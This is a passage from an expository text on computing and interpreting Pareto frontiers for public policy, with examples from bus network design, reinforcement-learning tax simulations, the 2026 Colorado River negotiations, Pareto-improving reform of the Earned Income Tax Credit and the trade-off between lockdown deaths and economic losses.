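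The sorting here depends only on dominance, so the dent doesn't count against C. But a small population can lose a good policy by chance, so it is sensible to keep a separate archive of every undominated policy found during the search.

Crowding distance works less well with more objectives. When there are two, sorting undominated policies by boardings also sorts them in reverse by coverage, so a plan's neighbours on one objective are its neighbours on the other. This no longer holds with three or more, and *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025) notes that a policy can have a crowding distance of zero while nothing else is near it. NSGA-III, a later version, instead spreads policies around reference points fixed in advance. A simple change to how NSGA-II breaks ties may also be enough, since *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) describes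 a variant with such a change that handles more than two objectives. Even with two objectives, the standard algorithm leaves uneven gaps because it removes many crowded policies at once without recalculating the distances. *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* (2025) obtained even spacing on straight frontiers with a version that adds and removes one policy at a time.

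The other problem with many objectives is that almost every policy ends up in the first layer, so sorting by dominance gives the search little direction. No tie-breaking rule solves this, so analysts have to merge objectives that move together or ask the decision-maker for some preferences.

Evolutionary search is the natural choice when the simulator is a black box and policies are too irregular for a solver. Its results aren't guaranteed to be optimal, because the search may have missed a better policy.

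### Slow simulators

Simulating a single policy for bus traffic or donor lung allocation can take minutes or hours. At ten minutes each, 100,000 simulations would take almost two years on one machine. A surrogate model is a fast approximation that replaces the simulator for most of the search. The analyst simulates a few hundred varied policies, fits a statistical model that predicts the results from each policy's features, and uses that model to search.

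The surrogate will be wrong in places, and a search is likely to favour policies whose performance it overestimates. The analyst therefore runs the real simulator on the most promising policies, adds the results to the data, refits the surrogate and searches again. Bayesian optimisation automates the choice of what to simulate next. One such method, ParEGO, fits a Gaussian process to Chebyshev scores. The Gaussian process predicts the score of an untried policy and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A policy with a mediocre prediction may still be worth simulating if the prediction is very uncertain.

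Emmerich and Deutz recommend surrogate methods for slow simulations, such as those in drug discovery and aerodynamic design. Surrogates are unnecessary when the simulator runs in a fraction of a second. If the analyst uses one, the published frontier should contain only results from the real simulator. Those results will still reflect any errors in the simulator.

### Checking a computed frontier

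Analysts rarely know the true frontier, so they usually can't measure how close their computed frontier is to it. The most common substitute is hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the chart that the computed frontier dominates, bounded by a reference point worse than all the results. If one set of policies matches or beats every policy in another, and the two sets differ, it has the larger hypervolume. But a larger hypervolume doesn't guarantee that a set matches or beats everything in the other, and it may still lack a policy that somebody would have chosen.

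The bus plans show how much hypervolume comparisons depend on the reference point. Measured from 40,000 boardings and 40 per cent coverage, the five undominated plans have a hypervolume of 2,036, and A and E alone have 1,000, or 49 per cent of the total. Measured from zero on both objectives, A and E alone have 87 per cent, so a search that found only those two could look successful despite missing the other three. C adds only 48 to either total, the area of the small rectangle that it alone dominates.

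Another measure, the epsilon indicator, gives the largest loss a decision-maker could suffer on any one objective because the search missed a policy. If the search had missed only C, a council wanting C could take B and lose 6 points of coverage, so the indicator would be 6. This is easier to interpret than an area, but it requires the true frontier, so researchers mostly use it on test problems.

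A wide gap between neighbouring results may mean that no policy exists there or that the search missed one. The analyst can use the constraint method to help tell which, by setting the minimum coverage just above the lower end of the gap.

Because evolutionary and learning methods involve chance, the analyst should run them several times from different random starting points. For any pair of results, such as 75,000 boardings and 75 per cent coverage, the analyst can count how many runs found a policy at least that good on both measures. The boundary of the results that at least half the runs achieved summarises a typical search. If the runs disagree, the search needs more time. Agreement is reassuring, but every run may still have missed the same region.

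The last check is to compare the computed frontier with the status quo and every plan that the staff have drawn up by hand. At least one computed policy should match or dominate each of these. If none does, the search has missed something. The analyst can also test the method on a version of the problem small enough to solve completely.

### Learning rules for repeated decisions

Some policies are rules for recurring decisions, such as how much water to release from a dam each day given the reservoir level and the season. Reinforcement learning finds such rules by letting a program act in a simulator, giving it a numerical reward after each action and adjusting its behaviour to increase the reward it receives over time. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the program receives a separate reward for each objective.

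A common approach is to combine the rewards into one score and retrain the program for each set of weights. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on a standard game in which a submarine looks for treasure and the most valuable treasure is the farthest away. The game's frontier has ten points, with a dent between its ends. With eleven sets of weights, weighted sums found only the two end points. Chebyshev scores, which in theory can reach all ten, found three. Pareto Q-learning found nine because it stores a set of undominated results for every action in every situation, while the other methods store a single combined score.

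The hypervolumes barely reflected this. Weighted sums scored 777.7 with two points, which is 97 per cent of the 801.8 that Pareto Q-learning scored with nine.

Shah and Jeewa could not use Pareto Q-learning in their second test, a larger game with three objectives, because it needs too much memory. In that game, weighted sums did better than Chebyshev scores, with a hypervolume of 71 against 49. A guarantee that some weights would make a point optimal is therefore of limited use when the learner can't reliably find the best policy for those weights.

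Other methods train many policies together. In *PA2D-MORL*, Hu and Luo (2024) train a population of programs to control simulated robots. At each stage they calculate a change that improves all the objectives at once, and later they give extra training to the programs on either side of the widest gaps in the frontier.

Reymond and colleagues use a single neural network for the whole frontier. Their program records its past actions and their results. Given the current situation, the results still to be achieved and the time left, the network learns to predict which action led to those results before. The program then sets slightly higher targets and adds the new attempts to its records. After training, a decision-maker can pick a point on the frontier, and the network chooses actions meant to reproduce it. Because this method doesn't combine the objectives into a weighted sum, it can reach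 points where the frontier dents inward.

Networks like these still have trouble with irregular problems. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a city in which a planner divides resources among competing demands, and tests four methods that take the decision-maker's weights as an input. The paper's own method, which uses a smoothed Chebyshev score, did well on a smooth frontier but struggled with dented and broken ones. In one problem, an objective earned nothing until production passed a threshold. Many of the learned policies scored zero on that objective, apparently because they stopped short of the threshold and wasted the resources they had already allocated. Public services often have similar thresholds. A bridge, for example, carries no traffic until it is finished.

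Jiang and colleagues also found that the method with the highest hypervolume on most problems could be unreliable. On three problems with five objectives, only 9 to 22 per cent of its policies were undominated by its other policies. In another test, with 100 demands and 100 resources, a more elaborate network roughly quadrupled the hypervolume but followed the stated preferences less closely. A council that gave more weight to an objective could receive a policy that did worse on it. This may be a more serious fault than a gap in the frontier, because the council would have no reason to suspect it.

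### The AI Economist

The best-known use of reinforcement learning to design a public policy is an experiment on income tax. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained a simulated government to set tax rates while simulated workers learned how to respond. The workers live on a grid, where they gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses, which earn them 10 to 30 coins each, depending on skill. Each worker tries to earn more after tax while working less. At the start of each of ten tax years, the government sets rates for seven income brackets, and at the end of the year it shares the revenue equally among the workers.

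Both the government and the workers learn, and each disrupts the other's learning. Whenever the government changes the tax rates, the workers' best behaviour changes too, and the government can't tell whether a tax is good until they have adapted. Early in training, high taxes can also teach inexperienced workers that working is never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced the disutility of labour and then taxes, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the government began to optimise.

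They compared the learned taxes with no taxes at all, with a schedule based on US federal rates, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that sets rates according to the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. Saez derived the formula for a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, so the right answer in that case was already known, and the learned taxes closely matched it.

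In the larger economy, the free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The main score was equality multiplied by productivity. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has all the money, to 1, when all have the same, and productivity is total income. On this score, the learned taxes beat the Saez formula by 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten in the same layout. The researchers had tuned the formula's assumption about how people respond to tax to maximize its score, which made the comparison fairer. The learned taxes did better even though high earners paid less by shifting income between years.

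These figures come from a handful of artificial workers, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the results are not ready for use as real policy. The experiment also didn't compute a frontier. The researchers decided in advance how to combine equality and productivity, so each training run searched for one tax schedule. Multiplying the two means that a 1 per cent gain in either offsets about a 1 per cent loss in the other, whatever their levels. On the bus plans, multiplying boardings by coverage would choose B over D by 5,888 to 5,880, a margin unlikely to persuade a council member who preferred D. The researchers also trained the government on a second score, a sum of the workers' welfare that gave more weight to the poor. The older taxes ranked differently depending on the score. The Saez formula always beat the US schedule on the welfare score, but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

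Later work has mostly changed the learning agents. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to set taxes and reports a better social outcome than the Saez formula in its simulation, with more equality and little loss of productivity. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models for the workers as well as the government, and *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) extends the problem to several groups. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) reports equality and productivity separately but still measures overall welfare by their product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the original ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that people respond to taxes only in the ways the simulation includes.

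The same simulations could produce a frontier. A researcher could require a minimum level of equality, train the government to maximise productivity, and repeat this for several minimums. This would take many times as much computing, since the workers would have to adapt to each new government. But a legislature could then see how much income the simulated economy would lose with each further step towards equality, and would not have to accept the researchers' formula for combining the two.

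## Uncertain forecasts, and the Colorado River negotiations

A computed frontier is a set of forecasts, and the town will learn plan B's real boardings only by running the buses. The forecast can be wrong because the simulation involves chance and gives a slightly different answer each time. It can also be wrong because the model misrepresents how passengers behave, an error that more runs won't reveal. Or the result may depend on something like fuel prices in 2040, for which nobody can give probabilities that everyone accepts.

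### The best-looking policy

Random error is a bigger problem in a search than in a single forecast, because a search selects high scores and a high score is partly luck. Suppose ten bus networks would each attract 80,000 boardings a day, and the simulator's error for each has a standard deviation of 3,000. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 84,600 boardings, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. With 100 networks, it will average about 87,500 boardings, or 2.51 standard deviations above, and with 1,000 networks about 89,700, or 3.24 above.

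These numbers come from the distribution of the largest error. If Φ(z) is the chance that one error is below z, the chance that all n errors are below z is Φ(z)ⁿ, and the average of the largest error follows from that. The bias arises when the analyst keeps the best score, even though each individual forecast is unbiased.

With two objectives, noise can create an apparent trade-off where none exists. Suppose 100 networks are identical in both boardings and coverage, so the true frontier is a single point. If the simulator adds independent noise to each measure, about five of the networks will look undominated, by the same recursion that counts undominated policies with random scores. Those five will slope downwards on the chart, as any frontier does. A council could then debate how many boardings to give up for better coverage, even though all the networks perform equally well on both.

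The policies usually do differ, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. If the true results also follow a normal curve, with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of a policy's lead over the average is real. That fraction is four fifths when the standard deviation is 6,000 for the networks' true boardings and 3,000 for the noise, and half when both are 3,000.

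Analysts can correct for this by simulating the selected policies again with new random numbers and publishing the new scores, because the new errors did not influence the selection. The Red River flood scores got worse in such a retest. Averaging 100 runs also cuts the noise to a tenth of that in a single run. Comparisons are more reliable if every network is tested with the same simulated weather and passengers, because a lucky day then helps all of them and has less effect on their ranking.

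### Tracing a frontier from imperfect scores

Noise can also lead a decision-maker to adopt a worse policy than they could have had. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, set a limit on this loss for policies that select individuals, such as a lender's choice of applicants. Selecting a person yields a profit p and a change in welfare w, either of which may be negative. If welfare has weight α and profit has weight 1 − α, the best policy selects everyone for whom

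(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0,

and varying α from 0 to 1 traces the frontier. In practice the lender has only predictions, p̂ and ŵ, and applies the same rule to those. Rolf and colleagues prove that

loss ≤ (1 − α) × average |p̂ − p| + α × average |ŵ − w|,

where the loss is the shortfall in the weighted score per person, compared with deciding on the true values.

A prediction error does harm only if it reverses a decision. To do that, it must push the person's combined score across zero, so it must be at least as large as the true combined score, which is the amount lost by making the wrong decision. If predictions of profit miss by 2 on average and predictions of welfare by 10, the average loss can't exceed 2 when only profit counts, 6 when the two are weighted equally, and 10 when only welfare counts. Welfare is usually harder to measure than profit, so this limit tends to be weakest at the welfare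 end of the frontier, which reformers care about most.

Rolf and colleagues tried the rule on data about abalone, a shellfish. They based the profit score on meat and shell, and the welfare score rose with age because harvesting older animals is more sustainable. With only 33 training examples, the rule still produced a useful range of trade-offs. With 16, the welfare predictions were so poor that giving them any weight lowered actual welfare. In simulations, more noise moved the attainable results further inside the true frontier and made them vary more between trials.

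The bound covers the loss from acting on bad scores, but not how much a published frontier overstates its own results. On a set of hand-labelled YouTube videos, the predicted frontier understated performance, though Rolf and colleagues warn that this was a lenient test and that a predicted frontier can also overstate performance. Using the bound requires some cases where the truth is known, to measure the average error. It also assumes that results add up person by person, which isn't true for a reservoir, because water released this year is unavailable next year.

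### When the model is wrong

If the bus simulator overstates boardings by 10 per cent on every plan, boardings will fall short of the forecast, but A to E are still the undominated plans. If it instead leaves out the bunching of frequent buses in traffic, and this affects only plan A, which relies on the busy corridor, A's true boardings might be 90,000 instead of 100,000. B, with 92,000 boardings and more coverage, would then dominate A, so A should not have been included at one end of the published frontier.

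Every further run of the simulator would repeat the mistake, so the analyst has to compare the model with something outside it, such as past changes to the network, a second model built on different assumptions, or a trial on one route. Sometimes the fault shows up only after the policy takes effect, as with the blood-type error in the US rules for donor lungs, which a later section describes. Since a search tends to favour policies that score well because of such faults, the most surprising points on a frontier deserve the closest inspection.

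### Futures without agreed probabilities

Some disagreements would remain even with a perfect model. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, call uncertainty "deep" when decision-makers don't know, or disagree about, the probabilities of the factors that drive a policy's results. The Colorado's flow is one example. According to Brad Udall and Jonathan Overpeck, in the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), the river's natural flow has been 21 per cent below the twentieth-century average this century, and 32 per cent below it in the past seven years. Climate projections and evidence of earlier droughts, including tree rings, also suggest less water than in the twentieth century. But the projections differ widely, and the flow varies so much from year to year that wet periods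 remain possible.

Many-objective robust decision making is a method for problems of this kind. Analysts first define the objectives, the decision-maker's options and the uncertain conditions, and connect them with a simulator. An evolutionary search then finds undominated policies, usually under a narrow range of conditions such as the historical record. Next, the analysts stress-test each policy in hundreds of possible futures and compare the policies' robustness, meaning how well they perform across those futures by some stated measure. They then look for the conditions under which the leading policies fail, and can revise the policies or the objectives and search again.

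The revision matters because the search could eliminate, before the stress test, a water-sharing rule that does slightly worse than another under twentieth-century flows but much better in a long drought. Analysts can guard against this by searching again under drier conditions.

Choosing the "stated measure" involves a choice about risk. An invented example compares three rules for cutting water deliveries across four possible futures. Early cuts leave more water in the reservoir, so later cuts can be smaller. The table gives the annual shortage in thousands of acre-feet (one acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres).

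| Rule | Wet | Normal | Dry | Very dry | Worst case | Largest regret | Futures with 600 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cuts | 700 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 900 | 700 | 0 of 4 |
| Gradual cuts | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 500 | 2 of 4 |
| Late cuts | 0 | 100 | 500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 3 of 4 |

Early cuts have the best worst case. That measure suits someone who could not survive a disaster, but it ignores every future except the worst. Regret is the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any policy on the list achieves there. Gradual cuts have the lowest maximum regret, 500, which occurs in the very dry future, where they cause a shortage of 1,400 and early cuts cause one of 900. A public agency that expects critics to judge it with hindsight might care about regret. Late cuts pass the 600 test most often. Counting passes makes sense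 if 600 is a real threshold, such as the largest shortage farmers can absorb, but it treats shortages of 601 and 2,500 as the same failure.

None of these measures requires probabilities, but the analyst's choice of futures can have much the same effect. Gradual cuts have the best plain average, at 700 against 775 for each of the other policies. If the analyst had included three very dry futures instead of one, early cuts would have done better than gradual cuts, averaging 817 against 933. A policy that passes in 75 per cent of the futures has a 75 per cent chance of success only if the futures appear in proportion to their likelihood, and people disagree about how likely they are. Regret also depends on which policies are compared. Adding one that does much better than the rest in a single future raises the regret of all the others in that future, and can change their ranking.

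### 463 policies for Lake Mead

Bonham and colleagues applied these ideas to Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam that supplies Arizona, California and Nevada. Each policy sets how much deliveries are cut as the lake drops past certain levels. They used an evolutionary algorithm and the Bureau of Reclamation's planning model of the river to find 463 undominated policies on eight objectives. Five of the objectives concern Lake Mead and its users, including the average shortage, the largest shortage and how often shortages occur. The other three concern Lake Powell, the upstream reservoir whose releases fill Lake Mead.

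The researchers then tested all 463 in 500 futures, which differed in river flow, in demand upstream and in how full the two lakes were at the start. They calculated eight kinds of robustness measure, more than 50 scores for each policy once every objective had its own. Their demonstration began with three limits from an earlier study:

- Lake Mead should be below 1,000 feet above sea level less than 10 per cent of the time.
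- Lake Powell should be below 3,490 feet less than 5 per cent of the time. Below that level, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate power and must release all its water through outlets that engineers don't trust for long-term use.
- The average shortage should be under 600,000 acre-feet a year.

They scored each policy by the share of futures in which it met each of the three limits. They then kept the policies that no other policy dominated on these shares and that scored at least 70 per cent on each, which left fourteen.

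When Bonham and colleagues looked at the worst result across the 500 futures, they found that five of the 14 policies allowed a largest annual shortage roughly a million acre-feet greater than the others did. The limit on average shortage had hidden this, much as a 20-year average had hidden floods on the Red River. The researchers removed those five and used regret to pick four of the remaining nine: one that favours storage, one that favours a low average shortage, and two in between.

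The researchers chose the limits and did the filtering themselves, so the exercise shows how a measure can mislead, but not what the river's users would have chosen. Such limits can also become outdated quickly. In August 2026 the federal government ordered cuts of 1.25 million acre-feet for each of the next two years, about twice the study's limit of 600,000, though the study's figure was meant as a long-run average. The stress test included starting levels for Lake Powell as low as 3,450 feet, low enough to cover the lake's actual level at the start of the new water year in October 2026, which was somewhere between 3,510 and 3,540 feet.

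### A shared model for seven states

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, 30 tribes and 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the Upper Basin, and Arizona, California and Nevada form the Lower Basin. In a normal year the Lower Basin is allowed to use 7.5 million acre-feet from Lake Mead. The rules for running Lake Mead and Lake Powell in a drought dated from 2007 and were due to expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs the dams, formally began work on new rules in June 2023.

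The Bureau of Reclamation wanted the parties to explore options before they took positions. With the University of Colorado and the company Virga Labs, it built a website where states, tribes and members of the public could design and test their own rules for the reservoirs. According to the Bureau's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* page, users could choose among up to 48 combinations of approaches to Lake Powell's releases and Lower Basin deliveries, and compare hundreds of strategies over more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions. The site hid who had created each strategy, even from the Bureau, so a state could test a concession without its rivals finding out. Bonham and colleagues, whose own tool the Bureau was expanding for this purpose, report that the Bureau also trained people to use the software.

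This was close to the procedure that supporters of trade-off analysis recommend, in which all parties use one model, consider several objectives and many possible futures, and see the trade-offs before choosing. The states still didn't agree, and they missed federal deadlines in November 2025 and February 2026, the Arizona Capitol Times reported. In January 2026 the Bureau published a draft environmental impact statement, the study that federal law requires before a decision of this kind. It named no preferred option so that talks could continue. The draft attracted 18,127 submissions, of which 785 were unique and most of the rest were form letters. Arizona's leaders opposed all five of the draft's alternatives.

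Meanwhile, the winter of 2025–26 brought the lowest snowpack on record. The Bureau cut Lake Powell's release for the year by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6 million, and began releasing extra water from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir upstream. By August, Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. *Band-Aid, not a cure* (2026), a CalMatters story from that summer, found that no state, water agency or federal official had shown the power or the will to break the deadlock.

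The final impact statement came out on 31 July 2026 with six alternatives, which the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) summarises. Amounts are in millions of acre-feet, and the shortages include assumed reductions for Mexico.

| Alternative | Annual release from Lake Powell | Largest Lower Basin shortage |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 8.23 in most conditions | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | mostly 8.23, at least 7.0 | 1.48 |
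| Supply Driven | 65 per cent of the average natural flow over three years | 2.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | set by the levels of both lakes, ten-year flows and Lower Basin deliveries | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 5.0 to 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Preferred, as modelled | 5.0 to 12.0 | 3.6, of which 3.0 falls on the three states |

Outside groups had shaped several of these. Enhanced Coordination drew on ideas from tribes and federal agencies, Maximum Operational Flexibility on a proposal from conservation organisations, and Supply Driven on discussions with the states. The impact statement compared the alternatives using methods for deep uncertainty. But an analyst drawing a frontier would want many more than six policies, and the preferred alternative wasn't a complete policy.

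### Two years of rules inside a ten-year range

On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department adopted the preferred alternative as a framework for 2027 to 2036. It limits cuts for the Lower Basin states to 3 million acre-feet a year and sets out how the Department will issue detailed guidelines, normally for two years at a time. Those guidelines will determine the size of later cuts and how the states divide them. To estimate the framework's effects, the Bureau had to model a "representative" version of guidelines that nobody had yet written. In frontier terms, the Department chose a region and a procedure for picking points within it later. It argued that this left room for an agreement, and that new rules could not wait for one because the old ones were about to expire.

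The first guidelines came out the same day. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), the Lower Basin must take 1.25 million acre-feet less than normal in each of the two years. Under a division the three states had proposed, Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet (27.1 per cent of its normal supply), California 440,000 (10 per cent) and Nevada 50,000 (16.7 per cent). The guidelines also provide for the three states to save at least another 700,000 acre-feet voluntarily over the period, and for a federally managed pool of water to reduce the effects on tribes. The Upper Basin has no mandatory cuts, although its reservoirs may have to release water to protect Glen Canyon Dam.

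Nevada sued three days later. Southern Nevada could lose more than 70 per cent of its allocation, according to the governor's announcement, *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior* (Galang, 2026). That is far more than the 16.7 per cent in the first guidelines, because the framework allows a wide range of cuts. Arizona asked to join the suit in October, and the Central Arizona Project, which carries river water to the state's most populated areas, did the same later that month. The project accuses the government of allowing an existing breach of the Colorado River Compact to continue, according to *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit* (Edwards, 2026).

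The Compact, the 1922 agreement between the states, bars the Upper Basin from depleting the river's flow at Lees Ferry, just downstream of Lake Powell, to less than 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. The basins dispute what this requires when drought as well as water use has reduced the flow. The dispute has become urgent because releases of 7 million acre-feet a year would supply only 70 million over ten years.

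Upper Basin officials see the cuts differently. Their farmers and towns have no reservoir like Lake Mead upstream and rely mostly on each year's flow, so they go short whenever the river is low. The Water Desk's *Fearing ‘catastrophic impacts’ from water cuts, Nevada sues feds* quotes a statement by Wyoming's negotiator, Brandon Gebhart: "We take involuntary, hydrology-driven cuts every single time there is a drought." WyoFile's *Burgum OKs Colorado River plan sparing cuts to Wyoming water use* reports that Gebhart called the August decision a positive step towards managing the river by the available supply. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had been blunter about the talks, telling the Las Vegas Review-Journal that a deal needs "two parties living in reality" and that Colorado would defend its Compact rights in court.

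By late autumn Arizona, California and Nevada were still trying to settle the details of their own smaller deal through 2028. Hager (2026), in *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks*, reported in November that the deal had stalled because California's water agencies couldn't agree on how to divide the state's part. In December Doug Kenney, who chairs the Colorado River Research Group, described interstate bargaining as "giving way to a new era of judicial decision-making".

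### What a shared model could not settle

A shared model can settle disagreements about how a rule would affect the reservoirs, but the fiercest argument on the Colorado was about who should go without water. Once the total cut is fixed, each acre-foot that Arizona keeps must come from another user. If each state's supply is a separate objective, almost every division of the cut is Pareto-optimal, so computing the frontier rules out very few of them. A search can still find rules that reduce the total cut or move shortages to years when they do less harm, but it can't determine how much of Nevada's shortage Wyoming ought to share.

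The states also had legal claims that the model did not value. Western Water's *Nevada takes Colorado River fight to federal court* (2026) notes that the federal review expressly did not resolve disputed readings of the river's laws. That was probably wise, since hydrologists can't decide what a 1922 contract means. But a state compares any proposal with what it expects if it refuses, including what it might win in court. If each basin thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a disputed million acre-feet, no split of that water gives both as much as they expect from a lawsuit. For a state negotiating in this position, the most relevant deep uncertainty was how judges would rule, which none of the 8,000 combinations covered. A later section covers the theory of such bargaining.

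The federal fallback also mattered, because each state had to compare a deal with whatever the Department would impose without one, and for most of the process nobody knew what that would be. The plan that emerged spared the Upper Basin mandatory cuts. If the Upper Basin's negotiators expected this, they had little reason to offer cuts. No public document shows whether they did expect it.

The case doesn't show that the tool failed, because it is a single negotiation, held with the tool in the driest year on record. The states reached agreement without it in 2007, but the lakes then held far more water and the cuts under discussion were smaller. Nobody knows how the 2026 talks would have gone without a common model. They might have collapsed sooner or produced a cruder federal plan. Shared analysis may or may not have contributed to the Lower Basin's proposal for dividing 1.25 million acre-feet.

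The best related evidence comes from a workshop, cited by Bonham and colleagues, in which seven of nine water managers changed their choice of policy when they saw trade-offs among four objectives instead of two. This kind of information can therefore change what an individual prefers, but those managers were not giving up anyone's water and could not walk out and sue. To learn whether a shared frontier helps parties who can, researchers would need to compare similar negotiations with and without one, or at least track how each party's offers changed after it used the model. Tracking offers would be difficult for the Colorado negotiations, because the anonymity that made the tool safe to use also prevents the Bureau from knowing which state tested what.

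## What a frontier settles and what it leaves open

If the council accepts its two objectives, trusts the forecasts for its seven bus plans and believes the search missed nothing, it can draw some conclusions without deciding whether boardings or coverage matters more, though it can also easily draw others that don't follow.

### Improvements and prices

The council shouldn't keep F, the present network, because B dominates it. But this argument supports only a move to B. A council that values a point of coverage at less than 625 boardings should prefer F to D, and one that values it at less than about 1,170 should prefer F to E.

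The council can also see what each move along the frontier costs.

| Move | Daily boardings lost | Coverage gained (points) | Boardings lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 8,000 | 14 | 570 |
| B to D | 22,000 | 20 | 1,100 |
| D to E | 20,000 | 6 | 3,300 |

These trade-off rates don't establish whether a point of coverage is worth 1,100 boardings, but they can help identify odd combinations of views. A member who thinks the move from B to D loses too many boardings per point of coverage, but supports going on to E, which loses three times as many per point, needs a special reason, such as a legal duty to reach 90 per cent of residents.

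Plan C is missing from the table because it lies in the dent in the frontier between B and D. Moving from B to C loses about 2,300 boardings per point gained, while moving from C to D loses only 570. A council that compared each plan only with the next one would probably stop at B, even if it were willing to lose 1,100 boardings per point to reach D. It therefore needs to know the loss per point for longer moves as well as short ones.

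### A tax reform that could leave nobody worse off

Dominance is a stronger argument when the objectives are people's own welfare, because then nobody has a selfish reason to object. Such cases are rare in public policy, but the American tax system of the 1970s seems to have contained one. In 1974, a single parent who earned more paid tax and lost welfare benefits, and often kept less than 30 cents of an extra dollar. Congress responded with the Earned Income Tax Credit, which from 1975 paid working parents 10 cents for each dollar earned up to $4,000, then shrank by 10 cents for each dollar earned between $4,000 and $8,000.

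Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen (2023), in *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit*, devised a test for whether a reform of this sort can help some people without hurting anyone. Imagine that the government slightly raises the marginal tax rate in a narrow band around income y, so that everyone earning more than y pays a little more. R(y) is the resulting change in revenue, scaled so that

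R(y) is the share of people earning more than y, minus the revenue lost because people in the band earn less, minus the revenue lost because some people above it stop working.

There are three ways for a tax system to fail the test:

- If R(y) is below 0, the rate at y is so high that cutting it would raise revenue.
- If R(y) is above 1, a tax rise would bring in enough to refund everyone more than the extra tax they paid.
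- If R is larger at some higher income than at a lower one, the government can cut the rate at the lower income and raise it equally at the higher one. People in between pay less, people above pay the same, and revenue goes up by the difference between the two values of R.

Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that if a system passes all three parts, no small change to the tax schedule can be a Pareto improvement, however many income bands it touches.

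They applied the test to single parents with two children in California in 1974. For the benchmark, they assumed that a 1 per cent fall in after-tax income would lead an average of 0.58 per cent of working single parents to leave the labour market. R was negative for incomes between about $1,500 and $5,400, and it rose between $5,000 and $6,000, so the system failed the test in two ways. Improvements were available even assuming that nobody would stop or start working.

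On the benchmark figures, the credit that Congress passed was not a Pareto improvement. No family's tax bill went up, but the credit cost the government revenue that somebody would have had to replace. One flaw was that it raised marginal rates on incomes just above $4,000, where they were already too high. The best reform would have cut rates on incomes between $1,246 and $5,748 and raised them from there to $10,250. It would have freed $12.60 in revenue per single parent for each percentage point change in rates. An expansion in 1979, which covered incomes up to $10,000, was a Pareto improvement.

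Whether the 1975 credit passes depends on how strongly parents respond to it. The figure used for that response is 0.58, and the credit would have passed if it had been above 0.84. Published estimates for single mothers range from well below 0.84 to more than 1. The model also holds wages fixed, so it would not account for employers paying less once the credit topped up earnings.

Several reforms may be Pareto improvements but help different people, so policymakers still have to choose among them. Bierbrauer and colleagues single out the one that frees the most revenue, and acknowledge that this choice requires a further objective.

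### Lives and livelihoods

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people disagreed about whether saving lives had an economic cost. In *The Great Lockdown and the Big Stimulus*, Fu, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate this cost for the United States. They combined a model of the epidemic with a model of an economy in which households differ in income, savings and occupation, and varied the length of the lockdown. For each length, they recorded the share of the population that died and the economic cost to the survivors. They measured the cost as the one-off payment, in months of a person's usual income, that would make up for the losses. They called the curve a "pandemic possibility frontier". Drawing it doesn't require putting a money value on a life, because deaths have their own axis.

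With no lockdown, about 0.3 per cent of the population died, and survivors still lost about two months' income on average because frightened people stayed away from shops and workplaces. A two-month lockdown cut deaths by about a third, or about one per thousand people, and raised the average loss to 3.4 months' income. Extending the lockdown to twelve months raised the loss to nearly seven months' income and saved relatively few additional lives. Beyond twelve months, the income lost per life saved fell, because a slightly longer lockdown could hold off a wave of infections until the vaccine arrived.

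Fu and colleagues suggest that this shape explains part of the public argument, because people who saw a mild trade-off and people who saw a harsh one may have had different lengths of lockdown in mind. The shape also puts the twelve-month lockdown in the same position as bus plan C. At a constant price per death, stopping at twelve months is never the best choice, because anyone willing to pay the high price of going from two months to twelve should also pay the low price of going on to seventeen, where the curve ends.

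Some policies moved the whole curve. In the model, the federal stimulus of spring 2020 cut the average cost of the two-month lockdown from 3.4 to 2.7 months' income and hardly changed the number of deaths. Taxes on socialising and on-site work, with the proceeds paid to the workers most affected, gave a better average trade-off than a blunt lockdown but spread the losses more unequally. Counting inequality as an objective could therefore put a blunt lockdown back on the frontier.

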